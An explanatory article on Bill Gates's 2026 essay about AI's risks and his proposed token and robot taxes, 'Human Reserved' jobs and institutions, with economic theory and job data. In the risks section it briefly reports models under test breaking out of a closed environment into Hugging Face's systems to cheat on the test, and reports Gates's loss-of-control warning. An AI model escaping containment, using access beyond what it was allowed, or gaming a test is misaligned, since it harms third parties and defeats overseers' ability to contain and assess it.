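# Bill Gates's August 2026 essay on AI: taxes on tokens and robots, "Human Reserved" jobs and new institutions

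## What did Gates publish, and what does the essay say?

Bill Gates published a long essay about artificial intelligence (AI) on his personal website, Gates Notes, on August 26, 2026. Its headline is "The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical", and the page also has a shorter title, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026). Gates argues that AI will permanently eliminate many jobs, and that governments have no plan for this or for the technology's other dangers. He proposes new national and international institutions to manage the change, and a "Human Reserved" category of work kept for people even where machines could do it. He also proposes taxes on robots and on AI tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill the use of their models.

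Gates co-founded the software company Microsoft and left its board in 2020. He chairs the Gates Foundation, a charity best known for its work on health in poor countries, and has worked full-time on giving away his fortune since 2008. Both careers show in the essay, where he is sure the technology will work and repeatedly asks what will happen to the poorest people.

The essay is 5,784 words long, according to the headline of the Wall Street Journal's *Three Takeaways From Bill Gates’s 5,784-Word Warning on AI*; most outlets, including CTV News, wrote "nearly 6,000". Two shorter versions followed. Gates's *Guest essay* is an abridged English reprint, and *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), in the newspaper Il Foglio, contains extensive extracts in Italian.

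### Why people underestimate AI

Gates begins with fairness, writing that AI will be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice", and that deciding which one it becomes should be the world's top priority. He sees no sign that leaders or experts are treating it that way. He thinks part of the problem is that many commentators expect too little of the technology, and he gives two reasons why they do.

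One reason people underestimate AI is that models still make mistakes. Not long ago they could not solve a simple Sudoku or count the R's in "strawberry", so it is hard to picture them taking over an accountant's work. Gates answers that researchers are fixing this quickly by building models that check their own output, and he expects AI soon to be much better than people at many tasks. The other reason is that people compare AI with earlier inventions, which replaced particular kinds of labour but left human thinking scarce and valuable. AI can substitute for the thinking. It also spreads faster than the personal computer did, because it runs on devices people already own and takes instructions in ordinary language (summarised in Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI*, 2026).

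Gates writes that he "would likely support" a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, if anyone had one, but adds, "I don't think that's going to happen." In a passage that Isidore quotes in *Bill Gates proposes major limits on AI development*, he says the geopolitical and economic incentives against slowing down are too strong. The rest of the essay depends on this judgement, and proposes ways to live with rapid progress in AI. The taxes would slow the replacement of workers a little, but Gates does not offer them as a way to slow research.

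### Three risks

Gates first discusses jobs. He expects entry-level and mid-level workers to suffer most, and names sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work among the early cases. He thinks robots will begin to compete for some tasks in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. He argues that these job losses, unlike the unemployment of the 1930s, will not reverse when the economy recovers.

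Gates then turns to deliberate harm. Information about making bombs, biological weapons and computer viruses was online long before AI reached the public, but he says AI helps people act on it, so criminals "with very limited skills" will be able to attack individuals, companies and governments. He says most people will experience this as fraud, disinformation, surveillance and deepfakes (convincing fabricated images, audio or video). The security experts he knows are scared about the next few years because attackers are gaining new abilities faster than defenders can fix the weaknesses.

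The same AI ability is often both useful and harmful. A model that helps a software maker find and fix a flaw could also help a thief find it. Gates makes the same point about biology. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, quotes him as saying that AI will lead to new drugs and vaccines, and that it will "also make it easier to design a deadly new disease". If that is right, a developer cannot simply leave out the dangerous ability, and Gates concedes that nobody has yet managed to separate it from the useful one.

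Gates says the tools that help criminals will also strengthen those who already hold power. Autonomous weapons let a government kill without a person taking part in the decision, and AI makes watching or manipulating public opinion cheaper and more effective. He also warns that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend" and that "we could lose control" as they grow more powerful. He says little about this, and Pringle observes that he cites no specific example of the technology's advances. Pringle offers one from July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models under test had broken out of a closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. OpenAI said they did this because they had fixed on the narrow goal of solving the test.

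The remaining risk is to children. Gates had few friends as a boy in Seattle, and learning to get on with different kinds of people took hard work and a lot of help from his mother. He doubts he would have made the effort if he had had an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. Such a chatbot is always available and never gets angry, so it could be addictive, and it spares children the friction that teaches social skills. Gates borrows a comparison from *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's book on childhood and social media, which likens children raised without small risks to trees grown in a greenhouse, out of the wind. He calls a companion that never upsets its user "a big, protected greenhouse".

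Gates also worries about schooling. AI could let people learn more than ever, but many may learn less because they let AI do their thinking. He cites a preliminary study that links heavier AI use with weaker critical thinking, especially among the young. That link doesn't show that AI use is the cause, since people who dislike hard thinking may rely on AI more. His case about AI companions has even less support, because it rests on a memory and an analogy with social media. Gates would presumably reply that governments waited too long for proof about social media. He notes that Australia, the United Kingdom and Norway are now introducing online protections for children, and that China has gone further, with rules against designs that foster emotional dependence and a ban on virtual relatives and romantic partners for minors.

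### The benefits

Gates insists that AI's benefits deserve as much attention as its harms. He says AI can read across scientific literatures, spot patterns that people miss and suggest which experiments to run. This would let small companies compete with rivals that have far larger research budgets. He mentions cancer treatment and nuclear energy.

Gates's health care example is a small American hospital with no specialist on site when an emergency arrives. He says nearly 2,000 US hospitals already use Viz.ai, a system that analyses scans for signs of stroke and alerts the medical team. He expects AI to help family doctors with diagnosis, explain test results and complicated medicine schedules to patients, and widen access to mental health care.

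Gates sees AI having its fastest effect in low-income countries on farming, which he says surprises people. Most farmers there get no reliable weather forecasts or sound advice on seeds, soil or disease. Gates says AI will soon give them better advice than the richest farmers get today, and he expects their output to rise substantially.

In public services, Gates sees a more modest use for AI: helping people with paperwork. He has met American families so overwhelmed by the forms for health insurance, student grants or food aid that they were tempted to give up. AI could do much of this paperwork with them, and save officials time too. In education, he wants AI to free teachers to work with individual pupils and small groups, and to preserve what researchers call "productive struggle", the effort through which pupils come to understand an idea. A well-designed tutor would explain freely when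 an idea is new, then withhold the answer later to check what the pupil has understood.

Gates says AI can do all of these things, but will not do them for everyone unless governments and philanthropies make sure it does. The stroke system is in use today, while the farming and tutoring gains are mostly forecasts. Gates heads a foundation that is paying to bring those gains about, which gives him both unusual knowledge and a reason to be hopeful.

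### What he proposes and what he promises

Gates wants elected officials, educators, health workers and community leaders to work out in public how to respond to AI, and he does not want AI companies to lead the response. He writes that some of the questions lie outside the companies' expertise and that, in a democracy, it is not their role to settle them. He also sees a role for religious leaders and praises Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal letter on doctrine) on AI and the human person.

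He then makes three proposals and calls new institutions "the highest priority". These would be national bodies able to direct policy across government departments, and an international organisation that borrows from nuclear inspection, aviation rules and the ozone treaties. "Human Reserved" would keep certain work for people, either because displaced workers could not easily change jobs or because a human ought to do the work. Taxes on tokens and robots would reduce the incentive to replace staff with machines, and the revenue would pay for retraining and stronger public support for people who lose income. Much of the press coverage focused on the reserved jobs and the taxes.

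Gates's own commitments are modest compared with his proposals. He promises to raise AI and fairness with lawmakers whenever he visits Washington, with heads of government abroad, and with the people who build the models. He will support creating the new institutions, and the Gates Foundation will promote beneficial uses of AI, including in Africa. He closes by urging leaders to act "before unemployment rises sharply, communities are hurting, and public trust has eroded".

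### What "token" and "robot" mean

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) defines a token as "a basic unit of AI computing". In practice, a token is a fragment of text, such as a short common word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages roughly three quarters of a word. Software splits text into tokens before a language model processes it, and the model then produces its answer one token at a time. Many systems split images and sound in a similar way.

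Each token takes some computing to process, so tokens are a natural unit of sale. Companies that sell other businesses access to their models typically charge per million input and output tokens, with a higher price for output. A 3,000-word contract is about 4,000 tokens, and a one-page summary of it adds several hundred. Many ordinary users pay a flat monthly fee, or nothing, and never see a token count. An AI agent, a program that carries out a long task by itself, uses far more tokens than a person asking a question, because it rereads its material at each step and writes out a lot of intermediate reasoning. The token count is therefore a rough measure of how much work the machine has done, but it doesn't measure whether that work replaced a person.

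Gates uses "robot" for a physical machine and "bot" for software that takes over office work. In his examples, an accounting worker loses out to a bot, and a worker earning $20 an hour loses out to a robot that costs $10 an hour. A token tax would thus apply to office software, and a robot tax to machines on building sites or in hotels. A robot that runs on a language model would seem to be subject to both taxes.

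### How Gates came to this view

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Gates published "The Age of AI Has Begun". PC Gamer reported that he compared AI's importance to that of the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. Fortune (2023) quoted him on how it might reduce "some of the world's worst inequities". He likened using AI at work to having "a white-collar worker available to help you" (*The Age of AI has Begun*, reprinted by SHRM). He raised the possibility that a powerful AI's goals might conflict with humanity's, but according to a contemporary summary, *[Linkpost] GatesNotes*, he thought the advances of the preceding months had not made the problem of control more urgent.

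That spring an open letter set off a debate about pausing AI development. Gates opposed a pause, saying in Reuters' *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'* (2023) that it would not "solve the challenges" and that he found it hard to see how one could work globally. In May he told an interviewer, "You definitely want the good guys to have strong A.I.," Fortune (2023) reported. In July, according to Fortune (2023), he looked to governments and business to manage job losses well, so that workers would not be left behind as they had been in the decline of American manufacturing. In February 2024 Fortune (2024) still described him as having dismissed fears of mass unemployment and foreseen a three-day working week.

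By January 2026 Gates's tone had shifted. Pringle (2026) introduces his annual letter, "Optimism with Footnotes", in *Read Bill Gates’s 2026 annual letter in full*. The letter's longest passage about the future concerns AI. Gates saw "no upper limit" on how intelligent AI would become, and he named two big challenges for the coming decade, misuse by bad actors and disruption of the job market. He suggested that society might shorten the working week or decide to keep AI out of some areas, an early form of the "Human Reserved" idea. He was unsure how AI would affect jobs, writing that cheaper programming might increase the demand for programs and that the effects were hard to model. The August essay repeats the hopes of the January letter, including the line about poor farmers getting better advice than rich ones, and adds harm to children and loss of control to the list of dangers.

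Gates was influenced partly by Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. He told The New York Times, in the interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that three advances in computing had stunned him: the graphical user interface (the windows and icons of a modern computer screen), which he first saw in 1980; the forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI's leaders showed him in 2022; and Claude Code in 2026. He judged Claude Code to be "in a meaningful sense better than I am" at programming. This is one person's impression, and Gates left full-time software work in 2008, but programming is the kind of work he is best placed to judge. He also told GeekWire that he used to regard losing control of AI as a problem for "many years from now", and no longer did.

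Gates has changed his mind much more about whether he wants a pause than about whether he expects one. In 2023 he could not see how a global pause would work and did not want one. In August 2026 he still did not expect one, but he would probably have backed it. He had also described his feelings about the speed of innovation in August as "more complicated" than before. In an open letter to the incoming US Congress on December 4, 2026, he went further and called them "different", as Fried (2026) reports in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*. In the letter, *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates also dismisses as "totally misleading" the idea that AI will affect society the way personal computers and the internet did. He had made that comparison himself in 2023, but he was then describing how important AI was, and in the letter he rejects the inference that the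 change will be neither radical nor rapid.

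## Why does Gates think AI differs from earlier automation?

Gates's forecast that many jobs will disappear for good depends on AI being unlike the machines that came before it. Machines have taken over human work for two centuries without causing lasting mass unemployment, so anyone who expects a different result this time has to explain why. Gates's explanation is spread across the essay. Put in order, it has five premises:

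1. AI can do the mental work that people moved into when earlier machines took their jobs.
2. The change will reach every sector quickly. Gates expects AI to transform law, customer service, medicine, software and manufacturing over about a decade, as Redmond Channel Partner reports.
3. Most of the new jobs will need skills that take many years to learn.
4. Competition forces firms to adopt AI. Once one company has used it to cut prices, its rivals must do the same or lose customers, and if the established firms refuse, start-ups will do it.
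5. Once AI can do a job with almost no errors, it needs no human supervisor, and companies have every financial reason to remove the person.

Gates concludes that without intervention there will be "far fewer" new jobs than today's total employment, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026). Taken literally, that is a weak claim. If a country with 160 million jobs lost ten million and gained ten million, its new jobs would be far fewer than its total employment, but the total number of jobs would stay the same. Gates needs the stronger claim that AI will remove more jobs than it creates, and the rest of the essay suggests that he means it. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) reports that he does not expect retraining to be enough, because AI will eventually outperform people at a wide range of work.

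### From farm to office

People who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies often point to the decline of farm work in the United States. Gates replies that this shift "proceeded over several generations and created new jobs where human cognition was required".

Gates is right about the speed. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900, 21.5% in 1930, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Between 1900 and 1970 the share fell by about half a percentage point a year. The number of farm workers kept rising until about 1910 because the whole workforce was growing. At that pace, much of the adjustment could happen as farmers' children took other work. If AI removed the same share of jobs in ten years, the change would be seven times as fast, and most of the people affected would be in the middle of their careers.

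Gates's account of where the farm workers went is too simple. Many of them, or their children, went first to factories, railways, building sites and domestic service. White-collar workers did not outnumber blue-collar workers in the United States until 1956. People who left farming could therefore do either manual or mental work, since the machines of the time were strong but clumsy. AI software alone would close off office work but leave skilled manual work open. Gates's argument covers the whole economy only if robots become capable too, which he expects to happen later than with software.

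Some farm jobs disappeared quickly. Machines picked less than a tenth of the American cotton crop in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. Many of the workers they replaced moved to cities, where factories were still hiring. Gates claims that AI will reach every sector, which could make such moves harder because displaced workers need another industry that is still hiring.

The office jobs that eventually replaced farm jobs also took years to learn. The United States prepared for them by building high schools. The share of 18-year-olds who had graduated from high school rose from about 9% in 1910 to about half by 1940, but this expansion educated the young without retraining their parents. This history supports Gates's worry about the transition better than it supports his claim that the losses will be permanent.

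### How automation removes and creates work

Economists often study automation by dividing jobs into tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known version of this approach in papers published in 2018 and 2019. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises it as three effects. Displacement happens when a machine takes over a task that people used to do. The productivity effect raises demand for workers in the tasks that remain, because automation makes a product cheaper and customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks that people do better than machines.

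Bank tellers illustrate all three. Cash machines took over much of the handling of cash, and the average urban branch in the United States went from 20 tellers to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more. They needed about 54% more branches to employ as many tellers as before, and they exceeded that. Fortune (2017) reported that teller employment had grown by 2% a year since 2000. Tellers also took on new tasks, such as selling loans and other services. But online and mobile banking then took over much of their remaining work, and the number of tellers fell from about 600,000 in 2007 to under 400,000 in the early 2020s.

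Fortune (2017) concluded that automation's effect on employment depends on demand, not on the technology. Gates partly agrees. He expects software engineering to lose fewer jobs than other fields because lower costs will create new demand, but only "as long as some tasks, such as design, are better done by humans". He still expects a net loss of software engineering jobs.

His condition about design matters because higher demand can preserve an occupation only while people still do part of the work. The amount of work for programmers equals the amount of software customers buy multiplied by the human work in each piece. If AI does half the work, sales have to double to keep every programmer employed. If AI does 90% of it, sales have to grow tenfold, and if AI does all of it, no increase in sales will help.

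Only Gates's premise about human thinking would break the historical pattern. New tasks create jobs for people only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. A general AI system could take over a new task almost as soon as a firm thought of it, so the reinstatement effect would disappear. Speed, long training and price competition would make the change more painful, but by themselves would not make it permanent. Price competition even helps create jobs, because it passes savings from automation on to customers, who can then buy more.

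The pattern was already weakening before ChatGPT. In their 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that over the previous three decades in the United States, machines had taken over work faster than before, while new tasks for workers had appeared more slowly.

Gates also denies that everyone whom AI replaces can move into the new work. A call-centre worker may need years to learn to build AI systems, if they can learn at all. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), by contrast, workers whom AI can replace move into building AI. During this move, their wage equals the price of the AI that competes with them, and once AI is the cheaper input, they all work in the AI sector. Nobody is left without a job, because the model lets everyone switch.

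### The end of supervision

Many people who use AI at work now check its output. Gates thinks these jobs will end when AI makes almost no errors. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives a reason to think people could lose some tasks sooner, including some they still do better than AI.

The paper treats a job as a sequence of steps. Suppose a person needs three minutes for one step, while AI needs two minutes but succeeds on only half its attempts. AI then takes four minutes on average to get the step right, one minute longer than the person. But the step may come between others that AI does well, in which case the person has to take over the work, understand what AI has done so far, and hand the work back. It can take less time to let AI run through the whole sequence and have a person check only the final result.

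The paper proves that if AI does such a step at a given level of reliability, it will still do so when that step and the ones next to it become more reliable. Better AI can therefore remove people from the middle of a job without outperforming them at every part of it. The calculation will be different where mistakes are serious. A company may accept occasional errors in routine letters, but a hospital has good reason to keep a pharmacist checking doses until errors are very rare.

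### Jensen Huang's reply

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the best-known reply to Gates in a television interview within two days of the essay's publication. He rejected the proposed tax and said AI would be "a net job creator at a scale that we have never seen" (Pringle 2026, *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*). He argued that when companies become more productive, "they don't lay off people, they hire more people", because most of them want to grow and higher profits let them invest. He also expects building data centres to create work for electricians, plumbers and other skilled trades. Huang accepts that AI will disrupt many jobs and says the affected workers will need support.

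Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on, so he has an interest in this forecast, but many productive firms do hire more people. However, a growing firm may be taking business from its rivals. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people to make 100 units. One adopts AI, needs only half a worker per unit, and cuts its price. Total sales rise from 200 units to 240, of which the cheaper firm makes 220 and its rival 20. The cheaper firm now employs 110 people, an increase, as Huang predicts, but its rival employs only 20, so the industry's workforce falls from 200 to 130.

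To keep 200 people at work with the new method, the industry would have to sell 400 units. Customers might instead spend what they save on other things, which would create jobs in those industries. This has happened many times, and it is the best argument for Huang's view. The argument is weaker if AI can also do those jobs.

The construction jobs may not last. A data centre needs far more electricians during construction than once it is running, so demand for them depends on companies continuing to build. This demand does support one of Huang's points, that an AI boom can raise the pay of people whose work AI cannot yet do.

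### If AI is better at everything

Even an AI that beats people at every task would not necessarily leave them unemployed, because of comparative advantage, an idea the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain trade between countries. A country can gain by importing a product it could make more efficiently than the exporting country, if this frees its workers to make something else in which their advantage is greater.

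Suppose that in an hour a person can either write one report or answer four customer calls. An AI system can write 20 reports or answer eight calls in an hour of computing time. The AI system is faster at both, but it is 20 times as fast at reports and only twice as fast at calls. At first a report sells for $10 and a call for $5. The AI system can earn $200 an hour from reports or $40 from calls, so its owner uses it for reports. The person can earn $10 an hour from reports or $20 from calls, so they answer calls.

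People keep the calls only because computing time is scarce. As companies build more chips, they produce more reports, the price of a report falls, and an hour of computing time becomes cheaper. Once that hour costs less than $40, AI can undercut the person on calls as well:

| Price of one AI hour | Price of a report | Price of a call | Person's hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $10 | $5 | $20 |
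| $20 | $1 | $2.50 | $10 |
| $4 | $0.20 | $0.50 | $2 |

A person answers half as many calls per hour as AI, so their hourly wage can't exceed half the price of an AI hour. In the second row, the person still has work but earns half as much. In the third row, few people would take the job, and in the United States the minimum wage would make it illegal. Comparative advantage ensures that people can compete at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on.

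The fall in pay from $20 to $10 an hour makes it harder for the worker to afford things that AI doesn't make cheaper. Rent of $1,000 a month, for example, takes 100 hours of work instead of 50. The fall looks less serious if the worker buys only reports and calls, because an hour's wage then buys ten reports instead of two and still buys four calls.

Gates's example of a worker who earns $20 an hour and loses the job to a robot costing $10 an hour fits this reasoning. If the two are equally productive, the worker could keep the job by accepting $10. But many American states have a minimum wage above that, and few people can afford to lose half their pay. The worker would therefore lose the job, even though economists might model the loss as a fall in wages.

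### What recent theory adds

People sometimes compare very capable AI trading with humans to humans trading with ants. Some people think AI would trade with us, because even a vastly superior AI has to give up one use of its time for another. Restrepo, who helped develop the task approach, makes a formal version of this argument in a paper. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the paper and the ant comparison in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*.

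In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work and that computing power will keep growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work (such as producing energy, food or scientific knowledge), which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work (such as crafts or hospitality), which does not.

Restrepo concludes that AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside AI. If AI did only half of it and people did the rest, the human half would limit everything else, because the number of workers cannot grow without limit as computing power can. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human. Restrepo's possible examples include customer support, which Gates expects to be among the first jobs to disappear. But Restrepo does not expect such work to pay well. It would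 stay human because enough people would do it for low pay that automating it would waste computing power.

In both kinds of work, a person can earn no more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them, as with the calls. The economy keeps growing but wages stop growing with it, so labour's share of total income falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

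Restrepo also reaches the more hopeful conclusion that total wages would be no lower than before AI. Workers could in principle live in a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so a competitive economy would have to pay them at least that much to work outside it. The argument assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If workers also need land or energy, AI companies can bid up the price, and workers in the zone could no longer produce as much. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AI would help expand the supply of such resources. Even if he is right, the result applies to workers as a group, so an accountant could still lose while an electrician gained.

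Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) also consider firms in *Organizing Intelligence*. The three Google DeepMind researchers present their results as scenarios, not forecasts. Their example has six coders who write badly, six writers who code badly, and two coordinators who do neither well but help the others work together. A coder or writer alone has a competence of 1.8 on the paper's scale, while a balanced team of the two has 5. A human team can therefore beat an AI that is better than the average person working alone.

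The researchers then introduce an AI of that kind, which any firm can copy for a fixed computing cost. All 14 people keep their jobs, but the price of what they make falls. Wages drop from 4.15 to 2.90 for specialists, about 30%, and from 2.41 to 1.30 for coordinators, about 46%. When the AI is better than every human at both coding and writing but no better at coordinating than before, everyone still has a job, but wages are only 0.39 for specialists and 0.48 for coordinators.

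People in this example accept such low wages because they would get only 0.25 by not working. In another version, Imas and colleagues raise that amount to 1, and people can lose their jobs altogether. This can happen gradually, when a firm that employs both people and AI cuts its human staff as the AI improves. It can also happen suddenly, when AI systems become so good at working together that all-AI firms undercut the human firms, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero. The sudden case closely matches Gates's warning that start-ups will adopt AI if established companies do not.

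### When each side is right

Huang's forecast holds if customers want much more of what AI makes cheaper and people still do an essential part of producing it. Both are true of some occupations today. Imas and colleagues add that current AI agents are still poor at coordinating with one another, which leaves work for experienced managers.

Gates's case becomes stronger as AI takes over the parts of work that people still do. But according to the theory, cheap and very capable AI would first reduce what employers are willing to pay, which is not the effect he emphasises. Whether people then lose their jobs depends on how far wages can fall and on what people can live on without work. Ordinary workers' living standards could fall, as Gates fears, even if nearly everyone stayed employed.

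The pace of change depends largely on whether computing power or AI's abilities limit automation. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually and total wages to rise as they do. If computing power is plentiful, firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it, and some workers' pay drops suddenly. People whose tasks AI still cannot do may earn unusually high wages for a time.

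Rough figures suggest that both could happen at once. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations per second. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain, so that capacity would match between 10,000 and a million brains, far too few to replace the workforce. But the paper estimates that a language model such as GPT-4 needs at most about 10¹³ operations per second for reasoning tasks, so the same capacity could run about a billion such models at once. If these estimates are roughly right, computing power is no great obstacle to automating the office tasks that language models can already do.

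Physical work may need far more computing power, because movements that people find easy are hard for machines. The paper argues that people could therefore keep essential physical jobs, and a share of national income, for a long time. Office workers would then face the rapid change that Gates describes, while builders and plumbers would have longer to adjust.

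## Do the job figures so far bear him out?

Gates's argument is mostly about the future, but he also writes that white-collar jobs are "already being hit modestly". He says that after generative AI came into wide use, employment "fell significantly among young workers" in the jobs most open to replacement, but not among their older colleagues.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports almost exactly this. The three Stanford economists first published the result in August 2025 and revised the paper two weeks before Gates's essay appeared.

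### Young workers in exposed jobs

The economists used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a rating of how far language models could take over or speed up the tasks in a job. Construction ranks low, for example, and software development ranks high.

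Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there are now 89 instead of the 110 there would be if those occupations had kept pace with the rest, a shortfall of about 19%. Meanwhile, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

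The shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it is still widening. Using the same data, Fortune (2026) reports that employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs fell 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and more than 4% a year after that.

Gates's sentence therefore describes the paper fairly, but the paper gives less support to his larger forecast. Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they see no economy-wide displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change among them has little effect on the total.

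Employers also reduced their young staff by hiring fewer people, and the economists found no sign that they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least. So far, the typical person affected is someone who never got the job, rather than someone who loses it to a bot like Gates's accounting worker. Layoff counts don't include people who were never hired.

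There may be exceptions in California. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), tracks AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the California researchers found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed occupations. Claims data can show layoffs quickly, but they leave out graduates who have never worked, because those graduates cannot claim.

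AI has hardly affected pay so far. Starting pay for young workers shows no clear relationship with AI exposure, although in theory cheap AI should lower wages before it removes jobs. Employers may be reluctant to cut salaries, at least in the short run. The payroll figures also cover only base pay, so they would not show a fall in bonuses or share awards.

The records cover less than four years since ChatGPT's release, so they can't yet establish that the losses are permanent. If people who miss their first job never catch up, the gap should spread to older age groups as they age. There is a hint of this among workers aged 26 to 30. At firms the economists followed from 2021, employment in this age group grew about seven percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. At firms they could follow from 2018, the difference was about five points,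 but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Many people in this age group found their first job before ChatGPT existed, so the next few years will give a better test.

### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Exposed jobs differ from other jobs in several ways that could have hurt young applicants after 2022. The economists adjusted for some of these differences and compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed:

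| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Suitability for remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Rising interest rates were an obvious possible explanation for the gap, since the US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. But the jobs that suffer most when borrowing becomes expensive, such as construction, tend to have little AI exposure. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) concedes that the available estimates of interest-rate sensitivity do not distinguish young workers from old, but the gap has kept widening even though rates have since come down. A slump in technology hiring does not explain the gap either, because the result is much the same without technology firms or computer occupations.

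The Harvard economist David Deming thinks remote work is more likely than AI to have caused the fall in junior hiring. He told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less willing to hire recent graduates into jobs they could do from home, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. New recruits learn less from colleagues who are not in the building. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the same pattern in AI-exposed jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

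Adjusting for education halves the gap, and after the combined adjustment the gap is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' skills, for instance, employers might have hired fewer of them with or without AI. But language models are good at the kind of written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education could remove part of AI's real effect. The two explanations are hard to separate in the data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

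Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level, and nearly all of that further fall came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The best evidence that AI contributed comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on how often people hand a task over to its Claude models and how often they ask for help with one. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand over tasks, and this relationship weakened steadily with age. Where people mainly ask for help, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

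The most reasonable reading is that something else started the decline and AI later added to it. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, points out that AI models could do very little in 2022. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their analysis, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024, when the models were much better and more firms used them.

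The 19% figure also shouldn't be treated as a national estimate. ADP's customers in the sample are larger than the average firm, and their staff work in more exposed occupations. The American Community Survey, a large government household survey, shows a gap of only about 2 points between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The two sources show similar gaps, both above 20 points, in professional services, information and finance. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than their peers. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference.

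### Studies that find little or nothing

Researchers who look at all workers together generally find no effect. Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, compared more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. He found no systematic difference in employment, according to the literature review in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). That doesn't contradict the payroll study, because the monthly survey has too few young people in each occupation to detect a change like the one in the payroll records.

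Humlum and Vestergaard had better data on who uses AI. They asked Danish workers whether they used chatbots and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They found effects very close to zero on both, even though workplaces had reorganised tasks and created some new AI-related roles. The estimates are precise enough to rule out large effects on the workers studied. They are less informative about people whom employers never hired, and Denmark's labour market also differs from America's.

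Brookings, a US think tank, and Yale University's Budget Lab ran a broader test. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the mix of occupations should shift away from those most at risk. The mix stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. This kind of measure is useful for ruling out an upheaval that has already happened, but it would change little if firms stopped hiring junior staff and kept everyone else.

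SIEPR reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 among the least exposed. It also cites a Census Bureau survey in which only 5% of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many of those report gains as losses. In another study, firms that bought business AI services increased their staff by 10% over the next two years.

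Jensen Huang could cite that last figure, but, like his argument, it leaves out rivals that may be shrinking. Firms that are already expanding may also be more likely to buy AI.

### Recent graduates

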